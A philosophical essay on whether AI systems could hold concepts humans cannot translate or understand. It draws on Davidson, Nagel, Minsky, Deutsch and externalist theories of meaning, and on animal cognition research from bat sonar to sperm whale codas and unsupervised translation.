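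Every description, whether in English, algebra or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. Someone could list all such strings from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order, so every description would have a numbered place. Mathematicians call such a collection countable. The properties that people can describe are therefore countable too.

The collection of all properties isn't countable, which follows from a theorem that Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. Suppose somebody claimed to have a complete numbered list of properties. Pick out an infinite series of states and number those too. The beginning of the list might look like this, with "yes" where a state has the property:

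| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Property 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Property 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Property 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| New property | no | yes | no | yes |

We make the new property by going down the diagonal and reversing each answer. The new property differs from property 1 on state 1, from property 2 on state 2, and so on, so it isn't in the list. Any countable list of properties therefore leaves some out. The describable properties are countable, so some properties have no finite description.

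Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only a finite number of possible states. A network with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties, because each state can either have a given property or not. For example, ten units that can only be on or off have 1,024 possible states and so 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Someone could describe any of these properties by writing a 1 or a 0 for every state, but there aren't enough short strings to give every property a short description. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description more than ten 1s and 0s shorter than the full list.

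Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They say that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions or noise, and that a model uses only a tiny selection of them. They propose experiments to test whether any of the properties a model does use fall outside human concepts.

They could concede more. The same proof applies to the possible positions of a football on a pitch, if position is a continuous quantity. Infinitely many properties of those positions have no finite description, but nobody thinks this puts football beyond human understanding. A trained network is also a finite computer file. Every distinction it makes follows from that file, so the file and a note on where to look are a finite description of the distinction. No real network could therefore use the indescribable properties in the infinite version of the argument.

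A description like that may be no more useful than the copy of the mortgage network that Yampolskiy imagined. If so, the distinction is unsurveyable, at least until someone finds a shorter description. Counting can't show whether the distinction is also untranslatable.

### What training rewards

Training gives a more direct reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. If two sets of weights guess the next word equally well, training doesn't favor the one whose activations match concepts people have. Pierucci and colleagues add that networks can in theory approximate a very wide range of mathematical functions, and the theorems that establish this don't require the functions to make sense to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans.

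But even if training doesn't reward a model for having human concepts, it doesn't follow that it rewards other ones. Unlike the ocean in *Solaris*, language models learn mostly from human writing. People choose their words according to the concepts they have, so tracking those concepts is a good way to predict the words. A model continuing a letter that begins "You have missed three payments on your" will do better if it has something like the concept of a mortgage. Companies then train their models further on human instructions and ratings. Pierucci and colleagues accept that all this should produce a large overlap between a model's concepts and ours.

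The overlap needn't be complete, because writing also contains patterns that no writer intended. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model that tracks a joint relationship between punctuation, sentence length, the position of a word and how deeply its clause is nested inside others, a relationship that has no name in any grammar book. But it can be described in one sentence, so it is weak evidence that some concepts are untranslatable. Training may well produce many concepts that nobody has thought of but that people could learn once someone pointed them out.

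A system that learns from something other than human writing is less likely to learn familiar concepts. An electronic nose detects chemicals with gas sensors that respond differently from a human nose, and a network trained on its readings may sort smells by differences that no language has a word for. People could still measure those differences and name them, as chemists have done with many substances they can't smell.

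Later training can also weaken the influence of human writing. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who trained AI agents to communicate in human language, then rewarded them only for success at a non-language task. Without extra constraints to keep the language normal, the agents' messages drifted away from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. This is evidence that human ways of speaking can wear away when nothing rewards them, but not that the agents acquired concepts people couldn't learn. Unfamiliar messages can express familiar concepts, as when two electricians text each other about fuses in abbreviations a customer can't follow.

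People who expect to understand such systems also rely on an unproven assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that when a network learns a method that works on new cases, humans can understand that method. They argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless this is true.

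## The case that any intelligence can be understood

Ayonrinde and Jaburi invite others to prove or refute their principle but offer no argument for it themselves. Philosophers and scientists had already given several reasons to believe something like it. The boldest is that the idea of a mind wholly beyond human understanding is incoherent.

### A language that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that another culture, or the scientists of another era, might have a system of concepts, or "conceptual scheme", that nobody could translate into ours. He noticed that people who described such gaps always did so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, said that Hopi, a Native American language, could not "be calibrated" with English, and then explained in English what Hopi sentences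 meant.

Davidson's case against a completely alien scheme has five steps:

1. Anyone who has a conceptual scheme has a language, and people whose languages translate into each other share a scheme. A completely alien scheme would therefore come with a language that we couldn't translate at all.
2. We would need some reason to call it a language. Since translation can't provide one, people usually suggest that a language is whatever organises the world or our experience, or whatever fits them.
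3. Organising doesn't help. Nobody can organise a closet without arranging the things in it. If the alien language sorts mountains, cabbages or feelings of warmth, it sorts things that we can pick out too, and we could translate much of it.
4. Fitting doesn't help either. A theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is just a true theory, so the alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
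5. We don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from translation, so we can't make sense of a scheme that is true but untranslatable.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which Davidson bases on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proposed a test for theories of truth. A theory of truth for German passes only if it implies, for every German sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of each statement translates the German into English. Davidson thinks this test captures our best idea of how the concept of truth works, so someone who could never translate a sentence would not understand what it means for that sentence to be true.

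That seems too strong. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but archaeologists don't doubt that it is writing, and they can sensibly wonder whether the clerks who wrote the tablets got their facts right. Davidson could answer that they are assuming somebody could translate the tablets if enough of them were found. The disagreement is over whether "true" still means anything without that assumption. Tarski's test can't settle it, because it applies only to sentences for which we have a translation.

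Davidson also considers a chain of translations. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian, and that a Saturnian tells us he is translating Plutonian, which makes no sense to us. Davidson replies that we should then wonder whether we have understood the Saturnian. We would have better evidence if the Saturnian listened to the Plutonians and then told us, correctly, where their next ship would land. But then we would have translated a little Plutonian, and the failure of translation would no longer be total. Davidson's argument is strongest here, because it is hard to describe good evidence for a language that is entirely untranslatable.

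### When only part of it fails to translate

A machine that learned from human writing is unlikely to be totally untranslatable. Pierucci and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that a model may share most of our concepts and have some that we lack. Davidson's five steps allow for this. He accepts that one language may have a word with no matching word or phrase in another. He says we can be clear about such gaps when they are local, because we have translated what surrounds them.

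Davidson has a separate argument about partial failure of translation. A ketch and a yawl are both sailing boats with two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl," he may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. You can do this because you already know most of what he believes and means. Someone interpreting an unknown language knows neither, and can only start by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson concludes that no evidence could force us to say that other people have different concepts rather than different beliefs.

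He was thinking of speakers we can interpret only through their words and behaviour. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the activations. Suppose a network keeps labelling ketches as yawls. Researchers could look for a pattern in the activations that tracks the position of the smaller mast. If the pattern gives the wrong position for these boats, the network has misjudged them. If it gives the right position and the network still labels them yawls, the network is using the word differently.

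Ayonrinde and Jaburi build a similar check into their definition of a representation. A pattern represents a property only if inserting the pattern when the property is absent makes the network more likely to respond as if the property were there. To run this check, researchers must already know which boats have the property, which is easy with masts. If a network tracked something that nobody could identify, researchers might find that altering a pattern changed the output, but they couldn't say what the network was getting right or wrong.

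Charity is also risky for anyone studying machines, because an interpreter who has to find agreement will usually find some. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. A pupil doing long multiplication gets the same answers as a calculator working in binary, but her method doesn't describe what the calculator does. Likewise, we might translate everything a chatbot writes into familiar terms and still be wrong about the concepts it used.

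Davidson argues that if we can't make sense of saying that conceptual schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either. He therefore doesn't conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts, and even someone who accepts his whole argument has no assurance that a machine's concepts match ours.

### People who never grow past nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel criticised Davidson and attacked the idea that whatever exists must be something people like us could conceive. Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel asks us to consider people whose mental age will never exceed nine, who can't grasp some truths that we can. There might be beings as far above us as we are above them, and they might grasp truths that we never could. We could think of such truths only in the most general way, as something that is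 the case, much as a child may know that her parents worry about money without knowing what the worry is.

Edward objects that Nagel only explains why this picture is intuitive. Nagel never discusses Davidson's reason for departing from it, an appeal to Tarski.

Nagel's example still counts against Davidson's claim that nobody could ever have grounds for thinking that other people's concepts were "radically different from our own". People with a mental age of nine could translate most of what adults say about food and the weather, so they would recognise adult speech as language. They could also watch two adults talk, sign some papers and exchange houses, and reasonably conclude that the adults had a concept they lacked. They would then come close to having the grounds that Davidson rules out. The example makes it plausible that a mostly translatable mind could contain things that some listeners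 will never understand. It doesn't show that a mind could be wholly untranslatable, since the people in it understand a great deal of what adults say.

Edward thinks Davidson can accept that some truths are beyond us. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess and asks why a player has resigned. The players show on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow, and tests show that this child will only ever be able to follow such explanations in simple positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as king and move. Beings much cleverer than us might likewise state a truth in plain English that no human could take in. Such a truth would be unsurveyable but still translatable, so Davidson could be right about translation even if some minds are beyond us.

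### The ideas that every mind might find first

Another argument starts from the tasks that any mind must perform, whatever language it speaks. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Minsky (1985) expected that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He called his own arguments for this "very weak".

Minsky's first argument is about economics. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and an animal needs food to sustain each part of its brain. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion possible combinations of them. A creature that stored whole scenes would never see the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. To learn, it has to pick out objects, which are groups of features that recur. To plan, it also has to represent causes and goals. Minsky expects aliens to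 have all three ideas because they face the same limits.

Computers have limits too, but different ones. A company can give a model far more memory than any brain has, and the model might then be able to use concepts too cumbersome for an animal. It would still have to group features somehow, because even a very large memory can't hold every combination. So a capable machine will probably have something like the idea of an object, but it may not divide the world into the same objects we do.

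Minsky's other argument is that some useful ideas have no close alternatives. If a number system left out 4, two and two would have to make 5, so 5 would become an even number. Similar changes would follow for every larger number, so only the names of the numbers would have changed. Treating 139 and 145 as the same number is worse, because their difference, 6, would have to equal zero, and six sheep would count as none. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or something vastly more complicated.

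Minsky also had some experimental evidence. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed set of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing all possible sets of rules, starting with the smallest, and examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most were soon repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer, which Minsky regarded as the beginning of counting. A machine that counted in a genuinely different way would need many more rules, so any mind that tried simple ideas before complicated ones would find ordinary counting first.

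This is decent evidence about counting, but about little else. Adding one symbol at a time is far from multiplication, and even further from the idea of a goal. Minsky says he only suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the way arithmetic is.

The order of the list also depends on the notation used to write the rules, just as Legg and Hutter's rankings depend on the reference machine. In another notation, something other than counting might come first. Training a neural network also adjusts billions of weights at once rather than trying programs from shortest to longest, so a network needn't learn simple ideas before complicated ones.

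Minsky accepts that his principle must fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations. He also allows that it may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when survival is still a concern. Even so, a few shared ideas could be a useful start. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed Lincos, a language for talking to aliens that begins with elementary mathematics and works up to social matters, and Minsky thinks much of it would work.

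Minsky's conclusion also depends on what he counts as intelligent. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram argues that swirling patterns on another planet can involve computation as sophisticated as anything on Earth, and he calls them "alien intelligence". Minsky had already considered storms and streams, and argued that it makes no sense to call them intelligent if nobody can say how their intelligence resembles ours. By "intelligence" he means the ability to solve hard problems, such as building a spaceship. This definition excludes the weather but doesn't require that we understand the problem-solver, so a machine could be intelligent and still be unintelligible.

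### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much bolder claim than Minsky. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other mind could. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who say their own principle closely resembles Deutsch's view, compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. An old laptop with a large enough disk could run a supercomputer's software, though very slowly.

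Deutsch thinks explanation works in a similar way. Once a creature can invent explanations and criticise them, no deeper kind of thinking is beyond its reach. A superintelligence would be faster than we are and would remember more, but people can make up for both with computers and notebooks. Defenders of cognitive closure argue that, just as rats can't grasp prime numbers, people may be unable to grasp some things. Deutsch can answer that rats don't invent explanations at all, so their failure doesn't suggest that people have a similar limit.

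The usual reply is that this argument depends entirely on unlimited time and memory. If a model performs a trillion multiplications to produce one word, a person doing one multiplication a second with pencil and paper would need about 32,000 years to reproduce it. She would then know which word the model produced, but she might not know why. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, when he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man seems fluent to people outside the room, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

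Deutsch doesn't equate carrying out a computation with understanding it. He expects an explanation to be much shorter than the calculation it explains. But the theorem about computers guarantees only that we could carry out the calculation, not that a short explanation exists or that a person could find and follow it. For example, with enough paper, the chess-playing child could write out every reply and check that each one loses, which would prove that the checkmate was forced. Deutsch also needs to show that the child could come to understand why it was forced.

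If he is right, no mind that works by computation is untranslatable. Some could still be unsurveyable in a human lifetime, and an engineer who has a week to decide whether a system is safe can't use an explanation that would take her 32,000 years to understand.

### Concepts that only the machine has

Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the issue for neural networks by comparing the concepts a machine has with those people have. Shared concepts present no special problem. People could learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort, a good explanation or a helpful translation. Any that people could never understand are "alien concepts", which are untranslatable in the sense used here.

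Under their principle, alien concepts may exist, but few or none of them matter much to what the machine does. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any mind within some class, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. In both versions, people have plenty of time and may use notebooks, computers and the best explanations anyone can devise.

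Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to future work to define which minds belong to the class. If the class turned out to contain just the minds that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition and would imply nothing about any particular machine. To make the principle a real conjecture, someone has to define the class in other terms, such as how a system learned or how much computing it uses, and then show that people can understand everything in it.

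The weak version also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention one possible measure, the share of variation in behaviour that an explanation accounts for. By that measure, a hospital might understand 99% of how its system writes referral letters. The staff can ignore the remaining 1% if it consists of minor choices of wording, but not if it determines which patients the system marks as urgent.

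The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests why alien concepts might be rare. The exact positions of the air molecules in a room make no noticeable difference to someone down the corridor, but the temperature does. A mind that has to predict what happens at a distance, whatever it is made of, therefore does well to track the temperature and ignore the positions. Wentworth expects many different minds to arrive at the same concepts for this reason.

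Minsky expected minds to share ideas because few simple ideas work. Wentworth expects it because of how the physical world works, so his hypothesis could cover trees and wheels as well as numbers. It is also easier to test, because researchers can check whether separately trained networks develop similar representations. But what a mind senses and does also affects which summary is worth keeping. A machine that assembled materials one molecule at a time would need each molecule's position and might have little use for the temperature. Even if Wentworth is right about most concepts, a machine could have a few unusual ones, and those could matter.

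### Saying what a strange machine is talking about

We may not need to share a machine's concepts to say what its outputs are about. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. She asks why that number is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, but nothing in it mentions credit.

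The bank then explains how SmartCredit learned. Its programmers gave it millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors' scores. With different training data, the same network might have judged people's political affiliations or predicted their favourite films. So the number seems to be about credit partly because of how the network was trained.

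Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes meaning depend partly on things outside the speaker. In Saul Kripke's well-known version, a name refers to a person because its use goes back, speaker by speaker, to an occasion when somebody gave the person that name. Someone who has picked up the name "Aristotle" is still talking about Aristotle even if everything they believe about him is false. Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of this kind are too closely modelled on human beings. A network has never been present when somebody was given a name, so they look for a more general link between a system and the world, starting with the system's causal history. They call the result "de-anthropocentrized externalism".

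On a view like this, a machine could be much stranger than Davidson allowed and still be understood. Davidson held that an interpreter must find a speaker right about most things before she can understand anything the speaker says. But SmartCredit's outputs could be about credit risk even if it were wrong about most applicants and reached its scores in a way no human assessor would recognise. We could state what those outputs mean without first finding that the system thinks as we do.

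This works best for the final score, because people chose what it should measure. Lucie also asks what 13,483, the output of a unit in the middle of the network, means. The bank answers that it means nothing on its own. An externalist could look for something in the training data that the unit learned to track, but nobody chose what that would be, and there may be no word for it. The bank could still say, perhaps truly, that 13,483 measures whatever feature of applicants the unit learned to respond to. That would tell Lucie what the number was about, but not whether to pay her credit card bill on time or stop following fans of French film on Twitter.

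## What animal perception and animal communication show

People trying to picture an unfamiliar machine mind tend to start with a bat, a talking lion or a whale, because humans have studied animals for far longer than any other minds unlike their own. A biologist can often say what a nerve cell in a bat's brain responds to, much as an externalist can say what SmartCredit's score is about, but she may still have no idea what the bat notices when the cell fires.

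### The small world of a tick

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the German word *Umwelt*, which means "surroundings", for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. His best-known example was the tick. A female tick climbs a bush and waits for a mammal, which she can neither see nor hear. When she smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a patch without much hair and bites. Uexküll reported that she will then drink any liquid of the right temperature, even if it isn't blood.

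The example of the tick is a good reason not to assume that other creatures divide up the world as humans do. But it doesn't show that humans can't understand how a tick does. Uexküll worked out which smells, temperatures and textures mattered to a tick without having its senses or appetite, and readers can quickly follow his account.

A language model has something like an Umwelt too. It receives text as a series of numbers, each standing for a chunk that is often a whole word, so it doesn't directly receive the letters inside. This is probably part of why chatbots were once notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The mistake seems less bizarre once you know what information the model receives, just as mismatched socks seem less odd once you know the wearer is colour-blind.

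### What biologists know about bats

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel argued that even a very full account of an animal's body and behaviour could leave out what its experience is like. A creature is conscious, he wrote, if there is "something that it is like to be that organism". He chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experiences, but many bats find their way by sonar, which most people have never used. You can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down all day and catching moths in your mouth, but Nagel thought you would learn only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

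Nagel argued that science becomes more objective by ignoring how things seem to any particular creature. Physicists get closer to the nature of lightning this way, and a Martian who couldn't see could still learn what it is, although he would never have the human idea of a flash. But an experience is how things seem to a particular creature, so ignoring that takes scientists further from what they want to explain. Nagel concluded only that nobody yet understood how experience could be physical, not that it is something more than physical.

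Biologists have nevertheless learned a great deal about how bat sonar works. Around 1940, Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed that bats avoid obstacles by listening for echoes of their own calls, which are too high for people to hear. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so the echo from a moth 1.7 metres away returns after a hundredth of a second. Some cells in a bat's brain respond most strongly to a particular delay, and therefore to a particular distance. James Simmons trained bats to choose the nearer of two objects, then replaced the objects with loudspeakers that played back each call after a delay. The bats judged these simulated distances about as well as real ones.

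A biologist can say what the bat is detecting, and change its behavior by changing the echo, without knowing how an echo seems to the bat. Those cells track distance, which is an ordinary human concept. Nagel's bat therefore doesn't show that a machine's reasoning must be beyond us.

Even the gap in experience may be only partial. Nagel noted that some blind people locate objects by the echoes of their own clicks or a tapping cane. He suggested that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine what a bat's much finer sonar is like. He also hoped that philosophers would develop concepts for describing the structure of an experience to those who couldn't have it.

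The puzzle about a bat is what its experience is like, but people also disagree about whether a language model has any experience at all. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that AI systems share neither our evolutionary history nor our biology, which are central to the case for animal consciousness. A chatbot can't settle the question by describing its feelings, because it learned in training to imitate how people write about theirs.

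### If a lion could talk

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." The remark concerns language more than experience. He didn't explain it, and readers disagree about what he meant.

Many take Wittgenstein to mean that words get their meaning from what people do with them. Early in the book, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings him one. A foreigner who watched for an hour could learn the word, because he knows what building is. Wittgenstein later says that we interpret an unknown language by relying on behaviour that all humans share. Lions don't build houses or make promises, so on this reading we would have nothing to connect their words to.

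Like us, lions drink, fight and look after their young, so a lion that made one sound whenever it headed for water would give a translator somewhere to start. Biologists have used the link between calls and behaviour to interpret vervet monkeys. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recordings of the monkeys' alarm calls when no predator was near. The monkeys tended to run up trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. "Leopard!" may not be the exact translation of the first call, since "Climb a tree!" would explain the same behaviour, but either is much more useful than no translation.

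Just before the remark about the lion, Wittgenstein describes someone who has mastered the language of a strange country and still can't understand its people. This suggests a different reading, in which we might translate everything the lion said without knowing why he said it or whether he was joking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we would understand a talking lion just fine but learn little from him about ordinary lions, because having a language would have made his mind so different from theirs.

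Chatbots are more like the people of that strange country than like a lion whose words we can't translate, because anyone who reads English can follow their sentences. But Millière and Buckner observe that users could easily get the chatbots of 2024 to retract a claim and defend the opposite just by suggesting that it was wrong. They suspect that a system without a stable point of view can't give its sentences a settled meaning. Translation wouldn't solve this problem, though newer models may hold their positions better.

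### What the whales' clicks have in common with speech

Sperm whales are harder to study than monkeys, partly because they spend about 50 minutes of every hour hunting deep underwater. They call to one another in codas, short bursts of clicks. Different clans use different codas, which suggests that whales learn at least some of them.

In 2024, researchers with Project CETI, a non-profit that hopes to translate sperm whale communication, analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales. They described a "phonetic alphabet" with four features: rhythm, tempo, gradual changes in length from one coda to the next (rubato), and an occasional extra click (ornamentation). ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks* describes a later study by the linguist Gašper Beguš and colleagues, who examined the sound of the clicks themselves. They found that some codas have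 one peak of resonance and others have two, which they compared to the vowels *a* and *i*. The a-codas last longer, and neighbouring sounds affect one another, as they do in human speech. The team had 3,948 codas from 15 whales, but only 1,144 were clear enough to analyse in detail, according to Shavit-Weiner's *Sperm whale clicks contain vowel-like patterns similar to human speech*.

Whales and humans last shared a common ancestor about 90 million years ago, so if the resemblance is real, it probably evolved twice. Beguš says in a Gizmodo article that the whales sound like an alien intelligence until you look closely and realise "we're way more similar".

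The similarity Beguš has found is in the patterns of sound. A drum solo also has rhythm, tempo and ornament, but nobody can translate it. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge that the meanings of codas "have not been established". He hopes his team will understand about 20 expressions by 2031, including verbs about diving and sleep.

Some of the structure is also in doubt. In *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Cordivari (2026) re-examined the 2024 data. If whales took turns as people do in conversation, one would often start soon after another had finished. Cordivari found this in 13.6% of successive pairs of codas. When he shuffled each whale's pauses, so that no whale could be responding to another, the figure rose to 23.4%. The whales therefore took turns less often than chance would predict. Their codas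 also overlapped in about 25% of pairs, compared with roughly 16% by chance. Both results assume that the whales were within about 750 metres of one another on average, because sound takes time to travel.

The extra clicks seemed to mark the edges of a sequence only under some rules for deciding where a sequence ends. The gradual changes in tempo passed every check. Different whales' tempos also tended to change together, but Cordivari got the same result after randomly shifting the timing to remove any influence of one whale on another. Nobody has shown that whales use the tempo changes to communicate.

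Researchers can look for meaning in animal calls by recording what is happening when the calls change. In *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, Bassi (2026) describes whales in the eastern Caribbean that shortened the gaps between their clicks and favoured one click pattern when vessels were nearby. The whales might have been communicating about the vessels, or they might only have been adjusting to the noise, as people do at a loud party. A translation that works for one group of whales might also fail for another. Simms (2026) reports in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world' appear to be evolving 2 different dialects* that sperm whales in the Mediterranean may be splitting into two groups with separate dialects.

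### Translating without a dictionary

No whale–English dictionary exists, so *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a computer could learn to translate from recordings alone, without any examples of correct translations. Engineers have managed this for English and French, but people write about much the same things in both languages, and whales don't communicate about many of those things. The proposed method therefore needs only a way to judge how plausible an English sentence is, which a language model can provide. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". The computer considers many possible translators and keeps the one whose translations are the most plausible overall.

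They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. Suppose you know no Welsh, but you know that sharks eat salmon and other sharks, salmon eat herring, and herring eat tiny shrimp-like animals. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* must be "shark". Sharks' only other food here is salmon, so *eog* is "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*.

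A single mistake in translating whale communication might go unnoticed. If a translator turns "reef" into "ocean basin", a whale's message that it has just returned from the ocean basin sounds believable. But if the translator makes this mistake consistently, its translations will soon describe the whale meeting many sea turtles there, and turtles don't live that deep. Over many recordings, such absurdities should rule out translators that are badly wrong.

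Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both English and the whales' language would give. If the whales were discussing something English has no words for, she might have to say "(something about echolocation)". They add that she might be able to give a better translation, because some people who have been blind from birth understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do.

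The theory's main results assume that different messages always have different translations, but the mermaid would give the same vague answer for two different remarks about echoes. The results also assume that the correct translator exists and is one of those the computer considers. Researchers could therefore use the theory to estimate how much data they need to find a translation, but not to discover whether whale calls have one.

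Goldwasser and colleagues prove limits on the error in two simplified models of language. In the first, each language is a network of facts, like who eats whom. With 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times this:

**log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)**

- n is the number of concepts in English, and r is the number in the whales' language.
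- d is the average number of links per concept, a rough measure of how complex the language is.
- α (alpha) is how far the two networks agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement.
- m is the number of recorded sentences.

Four times as many recordings would halve the second part of the sum but wouldn't change the first. If the agreement between the networks halved, each concept would need four times as many links to keep the first part the same. A more complex language is easier to translate in this model because there are more facts that a wrong guess can conflict with.

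However, the constant is large. Even if the two networks agreed completely and contained half of all possible links, the full version of the theorem would still allow an error above 10% for any language with fewer than 50,000 concepts. Goldwasser and colleagues call their work only a first step, and the formula is more useful for showing what makes translation easier than for predicting how well it would work with whales.

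The second model relies on speakers of both languages avoiding some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and doesn't assume that the language being translated has any structure. The error falls as recordings accumulate, but only until there are as many recordings as different messages in that language. For an animal with only a dozen calls, more recordings would soon stop helping. Neither model accounts for how long a computer would need to find the best translator.

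### Checking a translation that nobody can check

Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that would catch some faulty translators. The translator translates an exchange one turn at a time, without seeing the other turns. A judge then compares the translation with versions whose turns have been shuffled, and picks whichever makes more sense.

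In one invented example, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive. She replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the calf says it was fifty. The exchange makes sense only in that order. A translator that made up each turn would produce a sensible order only by luck, so the judge would prefer the original order to a shuffled one about half the time. But a perfect translator might do no better if the animals had little to say. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?", and shuffling their remarks makes hardly any difference.

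Paradise and colleagues checked the shuffle test on languages for which correct translations exist. Fifteen language models translated 100 articles from ten small Wikipedias, and GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs. The models' average scores had a 0.96 correlation with their averages on a test that used the English versions of the articles. For single articles the correlation was only 0.54, so the shuffle test is much better at ranking translators than at checking one translation. They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages unlike human ones, for which the correlation between the models' averages was 0.78. However, the models received a full description of each invented language, and nobody can provide one for whales.

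A translation can also score well on the test by getting the order right but the meaning wrong. Suppose that whales usually start an exchange with one coda and end it with another. A translator that turned these into "Hello" and "Goodbye" would score well even if the first really meant "I'm hungry". Paradise and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw when messages begin with a number, but they think people would notice it by reading the translations. A false greeting would be harder to notice. Cordivari's results suggest another difficulty. When whales keep calling over one another, it isn't obvious how to divide their exchange into turns.

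Researchers could instead play codas to whales and watch how they respond, as Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler did with monkeys. Paradise and colleagues prefer to avoid this because it can harm the animals. When other researchers played killer whale calls, male sperm whales abandoned their dives and gathered. Paradise and colleagues also argue that recordings are better value while translations are still rough. In their model, if a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, a translator that learns from recordings on a quarter of the budget will almost certainly have an error no more than about five percentage points higher than one that learns from experiments on the full budget. They accept that experiments may be worth more once translations become accurate.

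### Shared ancestors and shared words

A whale is a mammal that gets hungry and raises young, so we can guess some of what it might want to communicate, but we don't know which sounds would express it. A language model uses our words, but it has no body to feed and no young to raise, so we can't rely on those shared needs to guess what it might want to say.

Distantly related species can also develop similar abilities. In a 2021 book extracted on Literary Hub, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum notes that chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both make tools to get at insects, although their last common ancestor lived 320 million years ago. He thinks they evolved their intelligence separately because both needed to solve problems. This supports Minsky's view that minds facing similar problems will develop similar ideas. Kershenbaum adds that, on a pluralist view of intelligence, aliens with very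 different problems might be so unlike us that we wouldn't recognise their intelligence. A language model's main problem during training is to predict what people write, so on this view it should be more familiar than an alien, at least in the skills it needs for prediction.

A network is also much easier to study from the inside. Researchers with access to one can record the activity of every unit, then run the network again from the same state with one unit silenced. Nobody can do either with the cells in a whale's brain while it calls to its family. But finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and using a clever device to work out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but the pond doesn't use it for anything. So researchers test a pattern by altering it, much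 as Simmons altered the echoes his bats heard.

This control also helps when machines invent their own messages. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) tests whether a translation of such messages conveys the right beliefs and lets the two sides work together. In a driving game, researchers replayed a human player's recorded moves and messages to see how well a machine could cooperate using a translation. They could repeat the game as often as they liked, which nobody can do with an encounter between whales.

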